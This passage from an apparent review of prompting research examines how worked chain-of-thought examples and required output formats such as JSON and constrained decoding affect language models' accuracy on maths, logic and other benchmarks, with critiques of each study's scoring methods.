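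That last feature seems very important. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) tested prompts in which parts were moved between examples, so that one example might have another's answer. Accuracy was 91.7% with the original examples, 73.8% with the questions shuffled, 43.8% with the reasoning shuffled, and 17.0% with the answers shuffled. The prompt with the lowest accuracy therefore contained valid reasoning followed by unrelated answers.

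This also complicates the result for irrelevant reasoning. The reasoning about Patricia's hair ends in 21, which is the wrong answer to the question about chocolates, so the 11.0% reflects the effect of wrong answers as well as irrelevant steps.

Relevance here means how well an example's reasoning fits its own question. The example can be quite unlike the new question. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models GSM8K problems after examples about other subjects, such as sports or coin flips, and the models still reasoned mathematically. Some of these prompts did nearly as well as maths examples, and much better than the instruction to think step by step. Evidently, an example on a different subject can still show how to put together a worked solution.

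### Smaller errors and longer solutions

A single mistake does less damage than invalid reasoning throughout, at least in arithmetic. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, put one error into each example, such as 10 + 8 = 48 instead of 10 + 38 = 48. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did about as well on arithmetic as it had without the errors. On logic problems such as the coin puzzles, one wrong step often disrupted the whole chain. This may be because each step in those puzzles depends on the state of the coin after the previous one.

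Jin and colleagues argue that the number of steps matters more than whether they are correct. Longer examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.7% to 70.1%, and merging sentences to shorten the examples lowered performance to roughly that of a prompt with no examples. But the longer examples also included instructions to restate the question, set up equations and check the answer, which are useful in themselves. The researchers also reported the best-performing number of steps for each dataset, which favours the longer prompts. The experiment supports writing steps out in full, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

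### Harder tasks and ciphers

GSM8K was a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave Codex three examples per task. In one invalid solution, "not not True" becomes "not True" on the grounds that English does not allow double negatives. Every invalid solution still ends in the correct answer.

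On average, invalid reasoning did almost as well as valid reasoning and better than no reasoning. But results varied widely between tasks, and neither valid nor invalid reasoning was consistently ahead. Schaeffer and colleagues had the resources to test only one model, and they chose Codex because earlier results showed it doing best on these tasks.

While preparing their prompts, the researchers found errors in the published examples for at least three of the tasks. One example multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123 instead of 183. The original authors confirmed the mistakes. Nobody had noticed them from the scores, but that doesn't show how models would have scored with corrected examples.

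*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers, a task in which every step is easy to check. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". For most shifts, GPT-4 decoded almost no words when given one example that showed only the answer, but it decoded 32% of words on average when the example worked letter by letter.

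The researchers then introduced errors into the example in two ways. In one version, they replaced the decoded letters with random ones, so the steps spelled "wabi" but the answer was still "stay". In the other, the description specified a shift of 13 while the example used 14. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same in both cases. The model could still get the method from the rule stated in the prompt and from its training, since a shift of 13 is common on the internet. The example mainly showed it to work one letter at a time.

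Replacing the letters in GPT-4's own reasoning had a much larger effect than putting wrong letters in the worked example. When Prabhakar and colleagues told the model to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter and give only the final word, the benefit of working letter by letter disappeared. This matches the result with dots.

### One example or forty

If examples mostly call up an existing ability, one might be enough. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with code-davinci-002, the version of Codex that Wei and colleagues had used. They gave the model only one of the original examples, picked at random for each question. On most tasks, accuracy was between 0 and about 7 points lower than with the full set of seven or eight. On GSM8K, it was roughly 52% with one example and 60% with eight.

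To find out why, they tried each example separately on every question. If there are N examples and p_n is the share of questions that the model gets right with exactly n of them, the expected accuracy with one random example is the sum of p_n × n/N over all values of n. For instance, the model has a 75% chance of answering a question correctly if six of eight examples work for it. On CommonsenseQA, the everyday-knowledge test, 58% of questions were easy, meaning that at least six examples worked, and only 8% were hard, meaning that at most one did. Most questions therefore needed no particular example, a result that depends on the benchmarks as much as on the model.

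Chen and colleagues also report that one well-chosen example beats all eight. They chose the example for each question by checking which answers were correct, which a user with a new question cannot do. At least one of the eight examples led to the right answer on 83% of GSM8K questions, but this figure is closer to the score of a model that gets eight attempts at each question and only has to succeed once.

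Yang and colleagues increased the number of faulty examples to 40. They kept the answers correct but introduced errors into the reasoning. In GSM8K examples they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, and in examples about calendar dates they moved the dates by 30 days. The errors made little difference with four or five examples, as in the earlier studies, but with 40, accuracy on both tasks fell by about half.

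Yang and colleagues explain this as competition between what the model learned in training and the prompt, which gains influence as examples are added. Another reason may be that the errors in their examples all follow the same rule, which a model could learn from 40 cases, whereas each of the eight invalid solutions by Wang and colleagues goes wrong in its own way. Either way, the tolerance for bad reasoning that researchers found with a few examples does not extend to long prompts, so it is worth checking solutions written by another model before putting dozens of them in a prompt.

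### Limits of these experiments

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results cannot show whether examples still help reasoning models. Examples may even mislead them. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that applied a trick from an example to a similarly worded problem where the trick did not work.

The tasks were also mostly ones the models could already do to some extent. Wang and colleagues used only GSM8K and Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that require combining two or more facts. They left out tasks such as joining last letters because the steps are nearly identical and have no order to disturb. Models may learn more from examples when a procedure is unfamiliar, as the list-reversal case suggests, and errors in the examples could then do more damage. Wang and colleagues call for tests on tasks that models know less about.

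All of these studies mainly measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues also checked how many of the necessary intermediate numbers appeared in the model's reasoning. The share was 43.9% with valid examples and 39.8% with invalid ones, so the quality of the steps fell about as little as the accuracy of the answers did. But this measures whether the steps are correct, not whether they are faithful.

None of the studies asked models to state their confidence. Yang and colleagues came closest by recording the probability of each token as a model wrote its solution. In the case they show, the probabilities were steady after correct examples and fluctuated more after faulty ones. Faulty examples might therefore make a model less certain even when its answer stays the same, but no one has tested whether its stated confidence would also fall.

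## Comparisons across generations of models

Researchers test what worked examples still add for newer models by comparing two prompts that both lead the model to write out its reasoning, one with examples and one without. Kojima and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-3.

### A scoring error that favoured examples

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, repeated the comparison on newer open models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), and a few models from Google and Mistral. None of these is a reasoning model. The questions came from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to box its final answer with a typesetting command.

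On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt beat all the few-shot prompts once Cheng and colleagues changed the evaluation software to read the number in the box. Examples had seemed to help at first because the software took the last number in the output as the answer. If a model boxed 18 and then added that this was the income for each of 7 days, the software read 7 and marked the answer wrong. The worked examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, so models that had seen them tended to put the answer last.

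This first comparison was uneven because the researchers had corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then applied the correction to every prompt and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice, similarity to the new question and number of reasoning steps. In most cases the examples made no difference or lowered accuracy. Prompts with four or six examples that had many steps beat the zero-shot prompt on GSM8K for two models, but only by about 0.2 points. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse than the zero-shot prompt.

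The same problem appears in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, even though Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) read the answers more carefully, adapting their program to each model and dataset. Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.6% on GSM8K without examples and 96.1% with eight. The share of responses in which the program could not find an answer fell from 10.5% without examples to 0.1% with them. This drop accounts for nearly all of the gain.

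### Where examples still helped

With corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues found that examples did clearly improve problem solving in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and in two older ones, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is newer but much smaller than those two, did best without examples, so training seems to matter more than size. But the Llama 2 result may depend on the prompt, since Sprague and colleagues measured 29.6% on GSM8K without examples and 29.0% with eight.

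Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the usual examples were too simple for strong models by replacing them with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new examples generally worked better than the usual ones. They occasionally worked better than no examples, as when Qwen2.5 72B was given six of them before MATH problems, but any improvement over the zero-shot prompt was small.

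These results all concern mathematics, where models have seen many worked solutions in training. Sprague and colleagues ran the same comparison on other tasks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with reasoning, first without examples and then with them. In the team task, the model must find the best way to divide people between jobs. In the logic task, it must decide whether a statement is true, false or neither.

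| Model | GSM8K (8 examples) | MATH (4 examples) | Teams (1 example) | Logic (3 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4% → 86.4% | 47.2% → 41.2% | 44.0% → 59.6% | 52.8% → 76.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% → 96.1% | 64.4% → 61.9% | 65.2% → 89.2% | 50.0% → 82.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.6% → 93.2% | 63.5% → 65.3% | 58.0% → 56.0% | 52.8% → 80.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% → 94.2% | 69.6% → 71.7% | 61.2% → 75.6% | 47.0% → 59.0% |
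| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.4% → 90.6% | 54.5% → 54.7% | 48.8% → 90.0% | 45.0% → 90.2% |

On the team task, a single example raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 48.8% to 90.0%. The program could read nearly all the responses with or without the example, so unreadable answers cannot explain the gain. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step, getting from the facts to the answer, is complicated to describe but clear in an example. The same explanation would fit the logic task, where the model has to learn what counts as "neither". Examples without reasoning helped much less there, leaving Gemini at 42.5%. So the conclusion that examples only fix the format holds for school mathematics but not for tasks with their own rules.

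### Masked and scrambled examples

Cheng and colleagues ran two more tests to find out what strong models take from examples. In the first, they replaced the questions in the GSM8K examples with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage, returning to the zero-shot level when everything was masked. Because they used the uncorrected scoring here, the test largely measures how often the answer came last, rather than whether the content of the examples matters. The closing phrase helped even when it was the only part left, which supports the view that examples mainly taught the format.

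The second test used examples with half of the tokens replaced, all the words shuffled, or every word replaced. The Qwen2.5 models mostly did about as well as with the original examples. The largest sometimes did slightly better when half the tokens were replaced.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. They also cite maps of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes, in which Qwen2.5 7B gave the examples little weight. But their error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions. Adding the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, which changed the result on about one in seven of the 1,319 questions. Some of these changes may simply be the effect of a longer prompt.

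### What asking for reasoning adds and costs

Telling a model to reason also helps less than it used to, though how much less depends on the task. Sprague and colleagues collected from 110 papers 1,218 comparisons of model performance with and without written reasoning. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

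Their own tests of 14 models showed a similar pattern. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics, but only from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

To see why, the researchers split GSM8K problems into planning and calculation. The model first wrote its plan as a short computer program. It then either gave the answer at once, worked through the program step by step, or left the calculation to ordinary software. Most of the gain came from working through the program, and having a plan was usually not enough by itself. Software did the calculation better than the model did. So written reasoning seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which many commonsense questions don't require.

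Their GPQA result is hard to trust. GPQA is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would give 25%, and all 14 models scored between 18% and 29%, with or without reasoning. Models as different as Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o should not score alike, so something probably went wrong in the test.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) did find gains on GPQA in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a technical report from the Wharton business school. They asked each of the 198 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset 25 times per prompt, which also let them measure consistency. One prompt told the model to answer directly and another told it to think step by step, but neither contained worked examples.

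Among models without built-in reasoning, the instruction to think step by step raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gain for GPT-4o mini was 4.4%, which could be due to chance. But the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times often fell, for example by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a model goes from 5 to 15 correct answers on a hard question and from 25 to 23 on an easy one, its average rises even though it no longer gets the easy question right every time. Someone who needs dependable answers to easy questions may therefore be better off without the instruction.

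The instruction also made responses take 35 to 600% longer, typically an extra 5 to 15 seconds. Its benefit is smaller when compared with giving no instruction, because many of these models write some reasoning anyway. Part of its advantage over prompts that forbid explanation therefore comes from that restriction.

Meincke and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting gave reasoning models almost no benefit. Average accuracy rose by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini always got right dropped by 13.1%. Responses took 20 to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds. Telling a reasoning model to reason is mostly redundant, but a worked example could still give it a method it would not otherwise use.

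### When good examples hurt reasoning models

*From Harm to Help* tested this under conditions that should have favoured examples. The researchers took long DeepSeek-R1 solutions from a collection of 114,000 problems and gave each model the ones whose questions most resembled the new question. Two of the five models were smaller ones that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, so the examples matched the style of their training data.

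Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy for every model tested. On the 2025 AIME, one example cut it by roughly 6 to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, one example cut it by 1 to 5%, and three cut it by 4 to 8%.

The researchers propose two mechanisms. In the first, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps from the example. One example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem, about divisibility by 22, used the same digits, and the model declared that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. The model had not derived this step from the rules for divisibility, but the step was correct. The digits add up to 36, and if a number uses each of them once, divisibility by 11 requires two sums of 18. This case is therefore better evidence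 of copying than of harm.

The second mechanism is a failure to transfer the strategy. In a physics example, the solution calculated a particle's lifetime at rest, lengthened it to account for the particle's speed, and then worked out how far the particle travelled. The new question needed the same three steps, but the model left out the second and got too short a distance.

The proposed remedy, Insight-to-Solve, has the model solve the new problem without seeing the example's reasoning. The model first compares the two questions, then notes which methods from the example should carry over, and finally works from those notes. A longer version adds rounds of self-correction. On the AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 50.0% without examples, 54.0% with the basic method and 60.0% with self-correction.

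The method also uses more computation, which can raise accuracy by itself. When the same model solved each problem 32 times without examples and gave its most common answer, it scored 62.0%. On GPQA, the basic method raised its score from 59.5% to 59.6%. Insight-to-Solve prevents the harm, but these results leave it unclear how much the examples contribute.

### Two studies that report gains

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They report that prompts with worked examples or a step-by-step instruction improved the performance of reasoning models in 72% of cases, and that a single example usually worked best. A difference in models can't explain the conflict, because both studies tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on R1's reasoning.

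The scores without examples are more suspicious. In *From Harm to Help*, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 42.0% of the 2025 AIME without examples, but here it solved 6.7% of the 2024 exam, or two of the 30 problems. The table shows the results for all five models of this kind. A "reflection" is a phrase such as "Wait" that a model writes when it stops to check its work.

| Weights (billions) | AIME 2024, no examples | AIME 2024, five examples | Reflections per problem, no examples | Reflections per problem, five examples |
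|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 838 | 90 |
| 7 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 435 | 168 |
| 8 | 36.7% | 23.3% | 60 | 49 |
| 14 | 6.7% | 33.0% | 529 | 64 |
| 32 | 10.0% | 43.3% | 414 | 3 |

Ge and colleagues interpret the hundreds of reflections as overthinking, which examples reduce. A simpler explanation is that the models were stuck in loops. The researchers always selected the most probable token, which can cause endless repetition, and used a bare template with "Question:" and "Answer:". The 8-billion-parameter model had a different template and far fewer reflections. It was also the only model with a plausible score without examples. Adding examples lowered that score and its accuracy on GSM8K and on another competition, the AMC, but raised its accuracy on two other sets. The large gains therefore probably came from examples compensating for a faulty setup.

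A newer study, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used far more worked examples, between 16 and 128 per prompt. More examples often hurt models without built-in reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B, but the researchers report nearly steady improvement for reasoning models. Their detailed scores, which cover geometry and number theory problems from MATH and questions about detective novels, are less regular.

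| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3 14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Number theory | Qwen3 14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Detective novels | Qwen3 14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Detective novels | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

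Part of the irregularity comes from the order of the examples. When Chung and colleagues averaged over five random orders, Qwen3 14B's score in number theory rose steadily from 86.3% to 91.2%. In geometry, the order of the examples affected GPT-5.2's score more than the number of examples did. With the same 16 examples, it scored 80.4% when the topics changed gradually and 72.7% when they changed abruptly.

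The models were probably not learning methods from the examples either. In one test, the researchers kept all the geometry questions and answers but gave every example the reasoning from the first one. Going from 16 to 128 examples still raised Qwen3 8B's score by 8.1 points, compared with 9.4 for the intact examples. For Qwen3 14B, the gains were 3.6 and 6.9 points. So at least half of the improvement did not depend on the reasoning matching the question.

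Scoring may again be part of the explanation. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the reference, so a correct answer in another notation could be marked wrong. GPT-5.2's 76% in geometry seems low, given that DeepSeek reported 97.3% for the older R1 on 500 problems from MATH. If notation was the problem, more examples would help by showing how the dataset writes its answers. The researchers did not test this.

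### What explains the conflict

Chung and colleagues' results do not directly contradict *From Harm to Help*, because the results start at 16 examples and include no score for prompts without examples. Accuracy could fall with the first few examples and recover with more, or the examples in the two studies could have different effects.

There are two good reasons to expect different effects. The first is that *From Harm to Help* always used the most similar problems as examples. Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks this was worse than using the least similar problems or selecting without regard to similarity. Two geometry questions about right-angled triangles can look alike but need different methods. The most similar examples worked best for sorting bank customers' requests into categories, where similar requests usually belong in the same category.

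The other reason is the length of the examples. R1's solutions to the AIME examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the models could process at most 32,000. Three examples would fill more than half of that and leave less room for the model's own reasoning. Chung and colleagues used the short solutions that came with the datasets and allowed prompts of up to 131,000 tokens. Because of these differences, the number of examples is a poor basis for comparing the two studies.

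GPT-5.2 is the most recent model in these comparisons, and none of them tested it without examples. The newer GPT-6.1-Terra learned from examples in the graph puzzle described earlier, but with its reasoning off or turned down. These studies therefore don't show whether worked examples improve the answers of a current frontier model that is reasoning as it normally does.

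## Experiments on required output formats

Output tags and labelled fields make an answer easy for a program to find, but they can also change how the model gets to it. Most of the research is about JSON, a notation in which every part of the output has a name, as in `{"reasoning": "23 - 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9", "answer": 9}`. A schema specifies which fields the output must contain and what kind of value goes in each. Requiring such a format can affect accuracy in three ways:

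- The instruction may change how the model writes its reasoning, because it now has to solve the problem and keep to the format at the same time.
- The software that picks each token may block tokens that would break the format. This is constrained decoding.
- The schema may leave no room for reasoning before the answer, either because it has no field for reasoning or because the answer comes first.

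The first large experiment did not separate these effects.

### JSON in 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models with nine slightly different prompts per condition. In one condition, the prompt described the required fields. A stricter condition used JSON mode, which makes the output valid JSON. The table shows GSM8K results for four of the models when the prompt only described the format.

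| Model | Free text | JSON | JSON outputs a program could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that format requirements weaken reasoning and that unreadable output is not the main reason. This holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude's score fell by about as much as its share of unreadable outputs. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, Claude scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 74.7%, so most of the loss came from the specified fields rather than from JSON itself.

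JSON mode lowered accuracy far more on the last-letters task. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text and 1.8% in JSON mode, where all its responses put the answer before the reasoning. The model therefore answered without having reasoned, as in the test by Wei and colleagues that put the reasoning after the answer.

Strict formats helped with some classification tasks. When Gemini chose one of 49 diagnoses for a patient, it got 41.6% right in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode, perhaps because JSON mode limited its answers to the listed options.

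The free-text scores depend heavily on how the answers are extracted. Tam and colleagues used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.5% on GSM8K with this method, but 43.7% with a fixed pattern that looked for "The final answer is" followed directly by digits. That pattern misses answers such as "The final answer is $460". With the pattern, free text would have scored below JSON, and the study could have reached the opposite conclusion. The same kind of scoring error also distorted the later comparisons of prompts with and without examples.

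### The objection to the prompts

The company .txt, which sells software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts did not match. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool", but did not describe a tool, name any fields or mention JSON.

Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on that model with a better prompt, and the structured version did slightly better on all of them. On last letters, the same JSON prompt scored 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. The difference is six questions out of 150, so it shows no loss but is weak evidence of a gain. Kurt had also added a worked example in the exact output format, with four names as in the test questions, whereas the example in the original few-shot prompts had only two.

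The objection is convincing for JSON mode. It is weaker against the results in the table, because those prompts were well matched. Both versions told the model to reason before answering, and the JSON version named the fields.

### What blocking tokens does

Constrained decoding works one token at a time. The software checks which tokens the format allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this cannot make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. Let P(a | x, r) again be the probability of answer a given the prompt x and the reasoning r, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step of writing a. If the format allows a, its new probability is

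P(a | x, r) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

No Z is greater than 1, so the result is at least as large as before.

Suppose a model that has finished reasoning gives "9" a probability of 60%, "nine" 20%, and wrong numbers in digits the other 20%. If the format allows only digits, Z is 0.8 and the probability of "9" rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. The proof assumes that an answer in the wrong form is wrong, but someone who also accepted "nine" would have counted 80% as correct without the constraint.

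It also assumes that the reasoning is already written. A constraint that also covers the reasoning can block useful steps. For example, one grammar (a set of rules for which text is allowed) in the next study forbids "<" and ">" between XML tags, so the model cannot write an inequality such as x > 0 in its solution.

In experiments on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. On the last-letters task, with identical reasoning, it raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1%. But the constraint required exactly four letters, which revealed the answer's length. Rules like this, which restrict the answer's content, helped more consistently than rules about format alone.

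### The instruction or the decoder

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of the instruction separately from that of the decoder. It tested six open models and four available only through their developers' services, all with built-in reasoning turned off. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had only a part for reasoning and a part for the answer. The table gives average accuracy on competition maths, GPQA Diamond and logic puzzles, and the change in percentage points when the models had to use a format.

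| Model | Free text | Instruction only | Instruction and constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
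| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

In the open models, the instruction lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore occurred before the software blocked any tokens. The decoder effect was larger on maths in JSON, where the six models lost about 7 points with the instruction alone and 11 with constrained decoding.

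A likely reason for the loss in accuracy is that the format changes how much the model writes. In the open models, 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the free-text response to the same question. Correct answers turned into wrong ones least often when the two responses were about equally long, and most often when the formatted response was much shorter or much longer. Most of the loss remained when the prompt included worked examples or a description of the schema.

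On average, the instruction did not lower the scores of the three newer closed models. But GPT-5.4 nano failed badly when constrained decoding enforced a format other than JSON. It lost 59 points on maths in XML, and sometimes filled the answer tag with a remark about how to proceed instead of a result. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it on structured output mainly in JSON.

A few scores rose because the format made the model reason. In free text, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed the answers to 16% of the logic puzzles without reasoning. Requiring a reasoning field prevented this.

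Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite pattern on 200 GSM8K problems. Asking for JSON raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 90.9% to 95.1%, and constrained decoding lowered it only to 93.9%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.9% to 80.5% when asked for JSON, and then to 55.2% with constrained decoding. In an earlier run, Qwen scored just 27.2% in free text because a setting left its built-in reasoning on and it reached the length limit before answering.

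These results conflict less than they seem to. GSM8K is easy for Qwen3 8B, so a small distraction may do no harm there. The studies also scored answers differently: Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even when the format was broken, while Nguyen and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, which favours constrained decoding. Llama's 25-point drop fits neither study's average and shows that a constraint's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

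Enforcing a format also does little to make the content correct. In Verma's tests of calls to software tools, constrained decoding raised Qwen3 8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

### Heavy schemas

The formats in *The Format Tax* were simple. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a much heavier schema, with fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. These are the results on 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, averaged over three runs in most cases:

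| Model | Free text | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

On GSM8K, requiring JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Fan concludes that a required format hurts performance when the model has little capacity to spare, because keeping track of brackets and fields then competes with solving the problem.

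To check whether the long instructions caused the drop, Fan wrote a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. GPT-4o mini scored 53.7% with it, so the detailed instructions lowered its score by about 9 points and the JSON format by another 19, and having more room to write did not help.

Most of Haiku's loss with JSON came from the token limit. It reached the limit of 2,048 tokens in 49% of its JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below free text. This also explains why Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same model with their short formats.

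Fan then varied the size of the JSON schema:

| Model | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | Separate steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A schema with a single free-text field for reasoning barely lowered scores. But GPT-4o scored only 17.0% when the schema had no place for reasoning. The other models' scores fell much less, possibly because they were free to write steps before the JSON.

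Sonnet's 93.0% with the full schema is doubtful because two later reruns gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change on Anthropic's servers, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same, so the full schema may be less reliable than the table suggests.

Forced function calling, in which the model must reply by filling in the inputs of a software function, reduced accuracy the most, from 60% to 10% for GPT-4o mini. The model wrote no text before the call, so any reasoning had to fit into the function's inputs. When the call was optional, the model usually didn't make it, and accuracy was 57%.

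Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, on 133 AIME problems. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. Ten problems were answered correctly only in free text and three only in JSON. This difference could be chance, so it is too little evidence to say that frontier models show the same loss on hard problems.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If formatting interferes with reasoning, separating the two should help. Fan told the models to reason freely and then convert the solution to JSON in the same response. This recovered 87% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Haiku, though raising the token limit had worked about as well for Haiku. GPT-4o scored higher than with the plain free-text prompt, perhaps because the new prompt gave clearer instructions.

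Lee and colleagues used two calls. The first prompted the model for a free-text answer without mentioning the required format, and the second converted the answer into that format. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and lowered it in two. On GPQA, the two-call method sometimes scored higher than free text alone, by 7 points for Qwen3 8B, so the second call probably did more than copy the answer. It may have picked a letter when the first response contained no final choice. The method takes longer and uses about twice as many tokens.

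Nguyen and colleagues recommend a lower-overhead method, in which the model reasons freely and constrained decoding applies only to a short JSON answer at the end. This added fewer than 15 tokens per response.

Built-in reasoning has a similar effect because it comes before the formatted output. When Lee and colleagues turned it on, requiring a format changed the open models' average accuracy on each task by between −3 and +8 points. Reasoning did not help with writing tasks, where LaTeX still lowered the quality of the text. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonIF* that reasoning models often do not follow instructions about how to write their internal reasoning. Tags therefore mainly shape the visible answer.

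### Choosing a format

The XML format in *The Format Tax* is similar to the complete prompt given earlier, with one tag for free reasoning and another for the answer. Asking for it lowered the six open models' scores by about 4 points on average, and by 7 on maths. The three newer closed models' scores did not drop on average. Light tags are therefore a reasonable default for recent commercial models, but a small open model working on hard problems will probably do better if it reasons first and formats afterwards.

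A longer schema can also work if it leaves room for free-text reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems whose schema has a free-text reasoning field at the start of each part. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 0.8% of responses needed a second request to repair the format.

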